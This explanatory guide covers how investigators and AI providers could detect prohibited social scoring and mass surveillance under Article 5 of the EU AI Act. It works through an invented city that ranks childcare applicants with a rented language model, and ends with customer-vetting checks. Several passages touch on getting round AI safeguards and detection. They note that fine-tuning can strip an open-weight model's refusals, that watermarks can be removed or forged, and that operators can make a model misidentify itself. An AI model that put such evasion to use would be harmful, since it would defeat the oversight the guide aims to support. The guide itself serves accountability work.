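# Finding covert social scoring and mass surveillance built on permitted AI models

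## What the law bans when the model itself is allowed

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules set conditions that products must meet, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits when the score leads to them being treated badly without justification or in an unrelated context. Several others concern surveillance. AI companies add their own bans in the terms customers accept before getting access to a model (the trained AI underneath a chatbot or other product). Both kinds of ban apply to how a model is used, and owning, selling or running a capable language model remains legal.

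This makes breaches hard to see. Suppose a housing company rents a language model. On Monday its staff use the model to summarise repair invoices. On Tuesday they give it three years of tenants' complaints, late payments and social media posts, ask it to grade each person's reliability, and refuse to renew the leases of everyone with a low grade. The company may well have broken Article 5 on Tuesday, but the model is the same file on both days, so an engineer who inspected it would find no sign of this. Only the data, the question and the treatment of the tenants differ, and the model's maker can see at most the data and the question.

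*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an early 2026 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think tank, notes that the Act's chapter on high-risk AI classifies systems, while Article 5 prohibits practices. *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that some of the bans apply whatever the company intended, as long as the system has the banned effect. The wording on social scoring contains no intent requirement, so the housing company could break the law while believing it had only bought a way to sort files.

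### Models, systems and the people answerable for them

Article 5 applies to AI systems, meaning software that produces outputs for some use, and not to models on their own. The Danish digital regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system in its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025). A deployment is one organisation's use of one system for one purpose, and this is what an investigator has to find.

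The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. With language models, one organisation can easily be both. If the housing company writes a small program that sends tenants' records to a rented model and stores the grades, it has built an AI system and put it into service for its own use. It is then both provider and deployer of that system, while the model's maker is provider of the model only. If the staff instead type the same records into a ready-made chatbot, the chatbot's maker is the provider of the system and the housing company is only its deployer. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) include a public-sector version of the first case, in which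 an authority builds its own scoring system to predict fraud among people who receive household allowances. The Commission also says that an organisation remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud service, and the company hosting it may hold records that nobody else has, but the Act contains no role called host. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the "operators" as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A cloud company that resells a finished AI system looks like a distributor, but one that only rents out computing power seems to fit none of the definitions.

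The Act applies even to deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. Its exemption for free and open-source AI systems does not cover Article 5 practices, so a company that scores tenants with an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines) breaks the same rule, though it is harder to catch.

### The bans on scoring and surveillance

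Six points of Article 5(1) matter for scoring and surveillance.

- Point (c), social scoring: evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted characteristics, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The ban covers public and private bodies alike.
- Point (d), crime prediction: assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A system may support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.
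- Point (e), face databases: building or expanding facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from CCTV. There is no exception.
- Point (f), emotion inference: inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Point (g), biometric categorisation: sorting individuals by their biometric data (faces, voices, gait) to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religion or belief, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets remains legal, as does categorising biometric data in law enforcement.
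- Point (h), live identification: using remote biometric identification in real time, in publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement, outside three exceptions.

The three exceptions in point (h) let police search for missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and locate or identify suspects of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting. They need a national law that allows it, a fundamental rights impact assessment, an entry in an EU database and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first and request authorisation within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop and delete everything.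 They must also notify the data protection authority and the national market surveillance authority (the body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems) of each use. Whether a camera network is legal can therefore depend on documents kept elsewhere.

A language model that handles only text can breach fewer of these bans than a reader might expect. Points (e), (g) and (h) concern faces and other biometric data. Point (f) does not mention biometrics, but the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data. The bans on social scoring and crime prediction are therefore the most likely to apply to a scheme that runs on documents, messages and posts. A deployment that reads a million people's posts and labels each author's politics does not fall under point (g), because posts are not biometric data. Article 5 would apply only if the deployment led to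 unjustified bad treatment or fed a prediction of crime.

The Act has no single offence of "mass surveillance" in the ordinary sense of collecting or analysing data on large numbers of people without individual suspicion. Some forms of it are illegal and others are not. In the European Commission's own examples, a shopping mall that runs live face recognition to spot shoplifters does not breach Article 5, because this is not law enforcement. It would breach Article 5 if it did this on behalf of the police. Police who later run face recognition on stored CCTV footage to identify a protester are also outside the ban, though this counts as a high-risk use with conditions attached. To succeed, an accusation of mass surveillance under the AI Act has to name one of the points above.

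A deployment that falls outside Article 5 can still be illegal. Data protection law also applies, so a surveillance system with no legal basis for the personal data it processes is illegal regardless of the AI Act. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the use of face recognition in *Glukhin v Russia*, a case much like the protester's. Credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, which are lawful but resemble social scoring, are high-risk uses under the Act. But the duties for these high-risk uses start only on 2 December 2027, so until then an investigator cannot count on the documentation they would produce.

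### National security

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. A private contractor that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency is therefore exempt. The Act does apply to police forces, even when their task is to protect public security, and to EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex.

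The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells one system for both intelligence and police use, the Act covers that system. If an army's system later goes to a civilian authority, even temporarily, the Act covers it from then on. Governments cannot widen the exclusion at will either, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. Still, the organisations with the greatest means to watch a whole population are the ones most likely to be exempt, and a complaint about them under Article 5 will usually fail.

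### What providers have to do about their customers

The Commission says that suppliers of general-purpose systems must not put a system on the market if it is reasonably likely to behave, or to be directly used, in a banned way. They should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. Their contracts should exclude the uses banned by Article 5, and their instructions should give customers suitable information, including on human oversight. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards.

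These expectations have limits. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #24* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, notes that general-purpose providers may not see enough of how customers use their systems, and that they need only take measures that suit the circumstances. The European Commission also acknowledges that where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, the provider may be able to do little beyond giving instructions and excluding the use by contract. For example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know whether a customer is using it in a workplace, or for a medical reason that would make it legal. The Commission expects a provider to act once it learns of a banned use, whether through a report or its own checks on its platform.

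The Commission links this allowance to points (d) to (h) and leaves out social scoring. It gives no reason, though perhaps it thought scoring was easier to design against. But a provider whose model only answers a customer's program is no better able to see what happens to the tenants.

The guidelines allow providers to monitor for misuse "where appropriate", depending on how they supply the system and what information they have. This must not become "a general monitoring of the activities of the deployers", but the Commission does not explain where checking for misuse ends and general monitoring begins. A provider needs some monitoring to find breaches itself, though reading everything would create something close to mass surveillance.

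### A breach of contract and a breach of law

Providers' terms of use often go further than the law. The Act allows a provider to prohibit all face recognition, all tracking of individuals, or any scoring of people, whether or not the scoring causes harm. A contract can also bind customers the Act does not cover, such as a security agency or a company whose system has no connection to Europe. A practice the Act bans is illegal even if the supplier's terms do not exclude it. The Commission's example is an employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions.

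Whether a company has broken a provider's terms or the law determines what someone has to prove and what can follow. If a provider's terms ban scoring people by their social behaviour, its staff can close the housing company's account based on the requests alone. Proving a breach of point (c) takes evidence of what happened to the tenants as a result, which the provider almost never has. The provider can close the account without a regulator or court, but this ends only the company's access to that provider's service, and a fine requires a public authority and a legal finding. People who report on such cases regularly confuse the two, so a headline may say "illegal AI system" when a provider has closed an account for a breach of terms. The system may be illegal, but the closure does not establish that.

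### Dates, fines and supervisors

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but sources disagree about when authorities could begin to enforce them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The disagreement arises because Article 113 of the Act sets different dates for different rules. The chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, but the rules under which authorities investigate AI systems and order corrections applied only a year later, with most of the Act. During that year, the Act provided for fines but not for the procedure that would normally lead to them. The bans were still legally binding, and in the Commission's view anyone affected could ask a national court for an injunction.

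Breaking Article 5 carries the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each Member State decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public bodies, which is important for law enforcement bans such as point (h). EU institutions face fines of at most €1.5 million. General-purpose model providers face lower fines for breaching their separate duties, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A customer's illegal scoring scheme does not by itself put the model's maker in breach of those duties.

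Denmark's Law No. 467 of 14 May 2025 named the national supervisors. Its sanction powers took effect on 2 August 2025 together with the Act's penalties chapter, so Danish authorities had a basis in national law for enforcement a year before the Act's own enforcement rules applied. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen supervises the bans on social scoring, face scraping and emotion inference, and the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, supervises those on crime prediction and biometric categorisation. Because of Denmark's opt-out from EU justice policy, point (h) and parts of points (d) and (g) do not apply there.

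Elsewhere, the supervisor depends on who made the model. Under the 2026 law that amended the Act, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, is the sole supervisor of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. It also supervises AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU designates under its Digital Services Act. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI systems in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. National authorities supervise the rest, and the European Data Protection Supervisor handles the EU's own institutions.

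If the housing company's staff grade tenants in a chatbot from the company that made the model, the AI Office is responsible for the case, but if they use their own program built on the same model, a national authority is. A complainant outside the housing company will rarely know which tool the staff used.

There is little enforcement practice to learn from. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action over the Article 5 bans. In May the European Commission reported that national authorities were still being designated, and that governments saw a lack of practical experience and concrete cases for judging whether the bans work. When enforcement began in August, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) added that successful enforcement would depend on Member States giving those authorities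 adequate resources. The 2025 guidelines remain the fullest interpretation of Article 5, but they are not binding. The Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

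## What would show that a deployment is prohibited, and who holds the evidence

"Social scoring" is a legal conclusion, so an investigator has to establish it from observable facts, such as a program that sends names to a model, a database with a column of grades, or a family that has dropped down a waiting list. To do this, the investigator has to split the ban into its elements and find a fact for each one. The elements come from the 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. A case fails if any element is missing, however strong the others are.

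### The Veldmar childcare queue

An invented city, Veldmar, has 400 subsidised childcare places and 600 families that want one. The childcare office used to rank families by the date they applied. Last year the city's IT staff wrote a program that adds a step. For each family, it gathers three years of parking fines from the traffic department, neighbours' complaints from the housing office, and social media posts under the parents' names. It sends all this to a language model that the city rents, with a prompt to rate the household's reliability from A to E. Families rated D or E go to the back of the queue.

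The program put 90 families there. One had ranked 310th, high enough for a place. The parents had two parking fines, one noise complaint and a post making fun of the mayor. In June they received a letter saying that all the places had gone. It did not mention a grade, and they don't know that one exists.

Article 5 covers only AI systems, which have to infer something from their inputs. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen says that office software that fills in templates on a clerk's instructions is not an AI system. If Veldmar had written a fixed rule that sent every family with two parking fines to the back of the queue, Article 5 would not apply, however unfair the rule. So the investigator needs to show that a model read the complaints and posts and drew a conclusion from them. The city cannot defend itself by saying that the model's maker never meant it for this, because the Commission counts any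 misuse as use, foreseeable or not, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington.

The system also has to evaluate or classify people over a period of time. Households count, because the ban protects groups as well as individuals, though a score for a company usually falls outside it. The Act's wording could mean that the scoring itself must continue over time. The Commission instead asks whether the data cover a period, and it wants authorities to look at all the circumstances so that nobody can design a system to avoid the condition. On that reading, three years of fines is enough. It would still be wise to find out whether Veldmar graded the same families again at the next intake, in case a court decides that the scoring itself must continue.

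The evaluation must draw on social behaviour or personal characteristics, but the Commission interprets both so broadly that this element will rarely decide a case. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, address, the type of car someone drives and traits the system itself has inferred, such as Veldmar's "reliability". The score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A model's answer of "probably not a dependable household" would seem to count as a label too, so an investigator who searches a database only for numbers or letter grades could miss it.

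The score must also lead to the bad treatment, though it need not be the only cause. If the harm has not happened yet, the Commission accepts a plausible link where the system is intended to cause the harm or capable of causing it. The score can come from a different organisation, so Veldmar would not be exempt if it bought its grades from a contractor.

Human involvement makes this element harder to prove. The Commission first requires the AI's output to play "a sufficiently important role" in producing the score, but its example applies a different test, requiring the score to play such a role in the final decision. Veldmar meets both, since the queue reorders itself. If a clerk instead reviewed every D and E before moving the family, the investigator would want to know how often the clerk disagreed with the grade. If 88 of the 90 families still went to the back after a minute's review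 each, the clerk made little difference. The city could argue that the score did not play a sufficiently important role if the clerk read the files and restored half of the families.

Treatment is unfavourable if people fare worse than others because of the score, and they need not prove damage. Singling someone out for an extra inspection is enough. Rewards can also count, because favouring some people can mean disfavouring the rest. The Commission's example is priority for housing. Veldmar could not avoid the prohibition by describing its scheme as a bonus for families with an A.

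Finally, the treatment has to be either out of context or out of proportion. The traffic department collected the fines to enforce parking rules, the housing office collected the complaints to settle disputes, and the parents wrote their posts for friends. None of this has any apparent connection with who should get childcare. On proportion, the Commission gives an example close to Veldmar's, in which a municipality scores residents' trustworthiness from things like late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, then withdraws benefits from those with low scores. An investigator with limited time should probably start with context, because it depends on documents that record which office collected what and why, while proportion depends on a judgement that the city's lawyers can dispute at length.

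### Lawful scoring that looks the same

Genicot points out in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that public and private bodies in Europe already score people in many contexts. Most of these scores are legal, and they share almost every element with Veldmar's.

A bank that scores a loan applicant evaluates a person, uses years of repayment history, produces a number and may refuse the loan because of it. So far this is the same as Veldmar. The bank differs only in the last element, because it decides about credit using income, expenses and debts, which belong to that context. EU consumer credit law also bars lenders from using information from social networks or special categories of data, such as health or religion. A lender that uses other data can lose the exemption. The European Commission's examples of banned practices include a private credit agency that decides on housing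 loans using unrelated personal characteristics.

A welfare agency may estimate the risk of fraud using data that it collected lawfully and that are relevant to the allowance. The Commission considers the practice banned if the agency adds the nationality of a claimant's spouse, whether the household has an internet connection, or how the claimant behaves on social platforms. The added data can therefore make a fraud check illegal even when the same staff use the same software for the same purpose.

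In the Commission guidelines' example of prohibited scoring, an insurer obtains spending and other financial information from a bank that is irrelevant to eligibility for life insurance. An AI system analyses the information and recommends refusing the contract or raising the premium. Inside Global Tech summarises this as an insurer using people's spending and financial information to determine eligibility. The summary omits the two most important facts, that the data came from a bank and were unrelated to the decision, so a reader might conclude that insurers may not use financial data at all. The Commission contrasts this with a car insurer that records how customers drive and charges more to those who speed, which is lawful if the increase is proportionate to the risk. Unlike the spending habits in the first example, speeding affects the risk being insured.

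The Commission accepts an online shop giving faster returns to customers who buy a lot and send little back, because everyone else keeps the standard returns process. Veldmar could not use this defence, because the city has 400 places and giving one to a well-graded family takes it from another family.

The hardest case to distinguish would be a neighbouring city that uses the same model and the same A to E scale, but gives the model only payslips and employers' letters and asks it how urgently each family needs childcare. If the law there requires the city to rank families by working hours and income, the scheme is probably lawful. Someone who saw only the grades could not tell the two cities apart.

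When a market surveillance authority checks a scoring system, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer to show that the practice is legitimate. They have to disclose the types and sources of data, show that they collected the data lawfully and in a related context, and justify the treatment. The authority can therefore ask Veldmar why parking fines matter to childcare and expect an answer, while the city may ignore the same question from a journalist. No court has yet had to decide whether this burden of proof holds up when a large fine is at stake.

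### Face databases: a ban on collecting

The ban on building face databases differs in that it applies even if nobody is treated badly. The Commission divides it into four conditions: someone supplies or uses an AI system, the purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database, the method is untargeted scraping (copying content automatically and indiscriminately), and the images come from the internet or CCTV.

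In the Commission's example, a company's scraper searches social networks for images with human faces. It stores each image with its web address and sometimes the person's name, and turns the face into a string of numbers. When a client uploads a photo, the system searches the database for a match. The company commits the offence by building the database this way, even if no client ever uses it.

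Most disputes are likely to be about the word "untargeted". A scraper instructed to find one suspect, or a defined group of victims, is targeted and falls outside the ban. The main evidence is therefore the scraper's instructions, which could be a list of names or an open-ended order to keep every face. A company still breaks the ban if it scrapes one group after another until it has everybody, or if its untargeted scraping respects websites' requests not to be scraped. If it mixes targeted and untargeted searches, the untargeted part remains banned.

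Article 5's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images can apply to a database that is only temporary, as long as it can be used to recognise faces. The ban does not cover a service that takes one photo and searches the web for matches, because that search is targeted. A developer may gather faces to train a model that draws fictitious people, since the model identifies nobody. A database that existed before the ban took effect in February 2025 is also outside Article 5 if its owner has not since expanded it by untargeted scraping, so the dates on its files can decide a case. Data protection law still applies to such a database.

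The people in the database can usually provide little evidence, because they rarely know they are in it. The company has better evidence in the scraper's code and settings, as do the websites it copied from, whose server logs may show the visits. If the company sells searches to the public, an investigator can upload a photo of a consenting volunteer and see which web addresses come back.

A language model's provider would see very little of this. It might see a programmer ask for help with a scraper, which programmers often do for ordinary reasons. The ban also applies only if an AI system takes part in the scraping. The Commission does not discuss whether the ban covers a simple scraper that a language model wrote, but a scraper that picks out images containing faces will normally use AI to do so.

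### Who holds which piece

In Veldmar's case, four parties each hold different parts of the evidence. In the table, we assume that the city sends its requests directly to the model's provider and runs its own software on servers rented from a cloud company.

| Element | Model's provider | Cloud host | City office (deployer) | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system is in use | The account and its requests | The running program | Code, contract and invoices | Nothing, unless the city has announced it |
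| It evaluates people over time | Names and dated records in the requests | Stored files, which it does not normally open | Input files for each intake | The dates of their own dealings with the city |
| It uses behaviour or personal traits | The fines, complaints and posts | The same stored files | Arrangements with the other departments | What they did and posted |
| A score results | The model's answer | The stored grades | Grades and the model's reasons | Only what the city discloses |
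| Worse treatment follows | Nothing, unless a request mentions the queue | The queue, if the city runs it there | The queue before and after grading | The refusal letter |
| The treatment is out of context or disproportionate | A guess from the type of data | Nothing | The purpose and legal basis for collecting each type of data | What losing the place cost them |

The provider can have good evidence for the middle rows. If it keeps the text of requests, it may have thousands of examples of a model grading named households on their parking fines, which could be enough to show a breach of its own terms. But the city's software reorders the queue after the model has answered, and the letter goes out by post, so neither appears in the provider's logs.

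Ordinary engineering can hide even the middle rows from the provider. A careful programmer would replace names with case numbers to protect privacy. The program might ask the model to summarise the complaints in one request and rate the tone of the posts in another, then add up the results itself. The provider would see anonymous summaries and ratings but no household grade. Veldmar's programmer might not mean to hide anything, since many developers split tasks like this to save money or improve accuracy. The city would still be breaking the law, because in the Commission's view a score created "with the assistance of" an AI system counts.

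The city office holds the best evidence. A comparison of the queue just before and just after the grading may be worth more than everything else, if the investigator can get it. If the same 90 families moved to the back and only the grades came in between, the comparison proves that the grades caused the move. The next best evidence is the text of the instruction to the model, because it records what the office wanted to know.

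Gaps in the deployer's files can also be evidence. The Dutch tax administration kept a register called FSV, which recorded signs of possible fraud drawn from its own systems, other authorities and third parties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority found that the register had no legal basis and that the administration had not defined its purpose well enough. The case concerned data protection law, so it doesn't directly show how Article 5 applies. But a deployer that never wrote down why it needed the data will struggle to show that the data were relevant.

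The family has the letter to prove what it lost, and it can ask for more information. In its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. In a later case that the Commission's guidelines do not mention, about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind them. So Veldmar would probably have to explain the grade to a parent who asked. But the parents would have to suspect something first, and the letter gave them no reason to.

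The cloud host holds copies of nearly everything the city holds, but it has normally promised not to look at them, and encryption may prevent it from reading them. The host is useful mainly to an authority that can order it to preserve files before the city deletes them.

### What the access route hides from the provider

The table would look different if Veldmar had reached the model by another route, because what the model's maker can see varies a great deal from route to route. The law treats the routes alike. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, for the Commission, a supplier places an AI system on the market whether it offers the system through an API (an interface for other software), a cloud service, a download or a physical copy.

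The provider has the best evidence when the model runs on its own service, because every request and answer passes through its computers. It knows the account, the payment details and the times of use, and it usually keeps the text for some period. If the childcare staff had pasted the records into the provider's chatbot, the provider might also hold whole conversations in which they discussed what to do with the grades.

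Veldmar may get the language model through a reseller, for example by adding it to an existing contract with a large cloud company for email and storage. The cloud company then knows the customer and often runs the model on its own machines, so the model's maker may receive little more than usage totals and a share of the revenue. If asked, the maker could truthfully say that Veldmar is not its customer. The same thing happens when the city buys software from a small company that calls the model through its own account. The provider's customer is then the software company, whose requests may mix the work of fifty cities, and the provider would have to ask that company which requests came from Veldmar.

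Under zero data retention, the provider processes requests but does not store them or the answers. An automated check may still examine a request as it passes through, but if a journalist reveals the Veldmar scheme in September, the provider cannot look up what the city asked in June. It still has the contract and billing records, which might show a burst of several hundred similar requests each spring. That pattern fits a childcare intake, but also school enrolment or an annual tax mailing. Zero data retention is not suspicious in itself, since hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it.

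In a customer-controlled environment, the model runs in the customer's own cloud account or on its own machines, under a licence from the maker. The maker knows that the customer has the model, and perhaps how much the customer uses it, but sees none of the requests. It has to rely on the contract and on what the customer tells it.

With open-weight models, there isn't even a contract. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify these models without the developer's oversight or control. Modification can remove a model's safeguards, so if the original model refused to grade families on their social media posts, someone with the right skills could train it to comply. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025, a gap that had shortened over time. The gap hardly matters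 for a scheme like Veldmar's, because sorting complaints and posts into five grades requires nothing close to the best model available.

Deployers who use the hidden routes hold more of the record themselves. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. From December 2027, when this duty starts to apply, a city that runs an open-weight model on its own servers will have to keep its logs, while one that uses a provider's chatbot may have hardly any to keep. A regulator can demand these logs, but the duty doesn't help a provider or a journalist, and a city that knows it has broken the law has the most reason not to keep them.

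### Working out which model lies behind a service

If the access route is unknown, an investigator may want to find out which model a deployment uses, because that determines whose terms of use apply and which company might have records. It can also help establish whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the case.

Checking contracts, invoices and privacy notices is often the quickest way to identify the model's supplier, because they may name it. Asking the service is also quick, but unreliable. Its operator can instruct the model to give another name, and models sometimes misidentify themselves without being told to, partly because their training text includes other models' output.

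A more careful method compares behaviour. The investigator sends a fixed set of questions many times to the unknown service and to every candidate model. The questions should bring out differences between models, such as frequently used phrases, the wording of refusals, the most recent events a model can describe, or how it handles strange strings of characters. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the investigator compares patterns across repeated answers. The model whose pattern most closely matches the service's is the most likely candidate.

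The method can find only models that the investigator included. Hidden instructions from the operator, or further training on the operator's own data, change the answers. Models that share an ancestor can be hard to tell apart, and shared ancestry is common among open-weight models because so many people publish modified versions.

Some makers deliberately watermark a model's text by making the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that someone with the key can detect in a long enough text. A maker can also train a model to give a secret reply to a secret phrase, which would reveal a copy running on somebody else's machine. Bengio and colleagues report that developers apply such tools inconsistently, and that fairly simple processing can remove, degrade or forge watermarks and similar marks. Forgery is the more serious problem for an investigation, because a forged mark points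 to the wrong company.

None of this would help much in Veldmar. The childcare program has no public page where an outsider could type a question, and the single letter D is too short to carry a watermark or a recognisable style. The model may also have drafted the refusal letter, but proving that would show only that the city uses a language model to write letters.

Proving that Veldmar rents a particular model would not prove that the city uses it for social scoring. The finance department may use the model for invoices, and so may hundreds of other cities that do not score their residents. Evidence supports an accusation only if it would be less likely to turn up when the accusation is false, and an investigator would find the same match if Veldmar were innocent. Identification becomes evidence against the city only if officials have said in writing that they use no AI in the childcare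 office and the investigator can show that a model is answering there. The officials would then have to explain their false statement, though the explanation might still have nothing to do with scoring.

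## Checking who the customer is and what the contract allows

A provider's first chance to find a prohibited deployment is when a customer applies for an account. The provider can ask who they are, who owns their organisation and what they want the model for. Banks call this a know-your-customer check, or KYC. It catches customers who pretend to be somebody else, but Veldmar, the invented city that grades families in its childcare queue, can apply under its own name.

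### What AI companies took from banking

Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep out money launderers and people who finance terrorism. The main international standard is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against financial crime. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, the recommendation requires banks to verify clients' identities, find their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control them) and understand the purpose of the business relationship. It also requires banks to keep checking that an account's transactions fit what they know about the client.

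AI companies could copy banks' checks on identity and ownership almost unchanged, since a passport is equally good proof of identity for both. Checking a customer's purpose is harder. A bank that opens an account for a bakery can guess what the payments will look like, and it processes all of them, so it can ask why €400,000 has arrived from a shipping company. A provider that sells a city access to a language model "for administrative support" has no such expectations, because almost any text would fit that description. It also never sees the resulting action, which in Veldmar is a family being moved to the back of the queue.

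The law requires banks to check their customers and to report suspicious transactions to a public authority, which can compare reports from many banks. AI companies mostly have no such duties and run their checks by choice. A provider may never learn that a competitor closed the same customer's account a month earlier.

The number of customers and requests is another problem. Much of the early writing on KYC for AI concerned companies that rent huge amounts of computing power to train models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that those customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs, while people who use a finished model through an API send many small requests, often generated by software.

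### The steps of a check

Suppose that a software firm in Dublin applies for access and hides its plan to run a scoring scheme for a ministry in a country that the provider does not serve.

The provider first asks the person applying for an identity document, usually with a live photo to show that the document belongs to them. This stops one person from opening many accounts under different names, but it leaves the provider or its contractor holding copies of passports, which is a privacy risk. The check shows little about the firm, which can have a director with a clean record apply.

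Next the provider looks up the firm in a company register, checks that the applicant is authorized to act for it, and traces its ownership up to people or a state. The way the provider calculates ownership can decide the result. Suppose a parent company in the unserved country owns 60% of a holding company in Cyprus, which owns 70% of the Dublin firm. Multiplying the two gives the parent company a 42% share, so a rule against majority ownership would allow the firm. But the parent company controls the holding company, which controls the Dublin firm, so a rule based on control would exclude it.

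The provider also checks the names it finds against sanctions lists and other official lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for companies that sell AI chips abroad. At the end, the seller attests that it screened the customer, verified the owners and resolved any warning signs. The procedure's main weakness is that automated screening depends on the underlying data, and a skilled buyer can hide behind a complex corporate structure. Screening for social scoring has a further gap, because nobody keeps a list of organisations that score people illegally.

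The provider next asks for the customer's country and sector. The country determines which laws apply and whether the provider sells there. The sector indicates whether the customer makes decisions about individuals, as landlords, insurers, police forces and welfare offices do. The Dublin firm would truthfully list its sector as "software", so the provider also has to ask who will use the product.

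The customer then states its purpose, often in a sentence or two, and the provider compares it with whatever else it knows about the customer. For example, if a firm describes a customer service chatbot but expects four million requests every January and none in other months, the provider should call to ask why.

The provider uses all this to assign a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny the customer gets. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on identifying AI agents, notes that banks already face heavier KYC duties than coffee shops. Tiers are better based on whether the customer's decisions can deprive somebody of a home, a job, a benefit or their liberty than on how much the customer spends. Grading 600 families would probably cost Veldmar less than €20, so a provider that reviews only its biggest accounts would never review Veldmar's.

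Finally, the provider should repeat the check when something changes, such as the owner, the country, the product or the volume of use. The Dublin firm might be honest when it applies and then sell itself to the ministry a year later. A yearly check could miss the sale for months.

### What providers ask for now

Current practice covers some of these steps. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification for developers who want its most advanced models. Someone at the organisation has to submit a government-issued ID from a country OpenAI serves, and one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China. Its chief executive later wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department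 of War* (2026) that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

For the strongest models, providers may also ask about the customer's work. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

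Ansari compared the practices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business and found that their account checks fall short of the know-your-customer checks that regulators require of banks. Providers also reserve their closest vetting for access to models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a scheme like Veldmar's does not need those models.

### Why the childcare office passes

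Veldmar would pass every step above. The applicant is a real employee with a real passport. The legal entity is a city with no hidden owner, is in a country the provider serves, and is not on any list. If the form asks for a purpose, the employee writes "administrative support for municipal services", which is true.

Three extra questions would bring the provider closer to the scheme.

- **Whose data will you send?** An honest answer would mention the fines, complaints and posts, the out-of-context data that could make the scoring illegal.
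- **What decision follows from the output?** The answer would be the order of the childcare queue, which the provider cannot see for itself.
- **Who can appeal, and how?** Parents who do not know about the grade cannot contest it. Bad appeal arrangements do not make a scheme social scoring, but they are a reason to look further.

The form works better if it asks about facts, because a person can answer those questions without knowing the law. If it asked "Will you use the model for social scoring?", the employee would tick "no" in good faith, because nobody in the office thinks of the queue that way.

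The provider would also have to ask at the right time. Veldmar's purchasing department may have signed the contract a year before the IT staff wrote the grading program, when the city only wanted help with letters. The provider would need to ask again when the childcare program started sending requests, a change it may not notice unless it monitors use. Some customers will lie, but a false written answer still gives the provider a clear reason to close the account and gives a regulator a document to question the city about.

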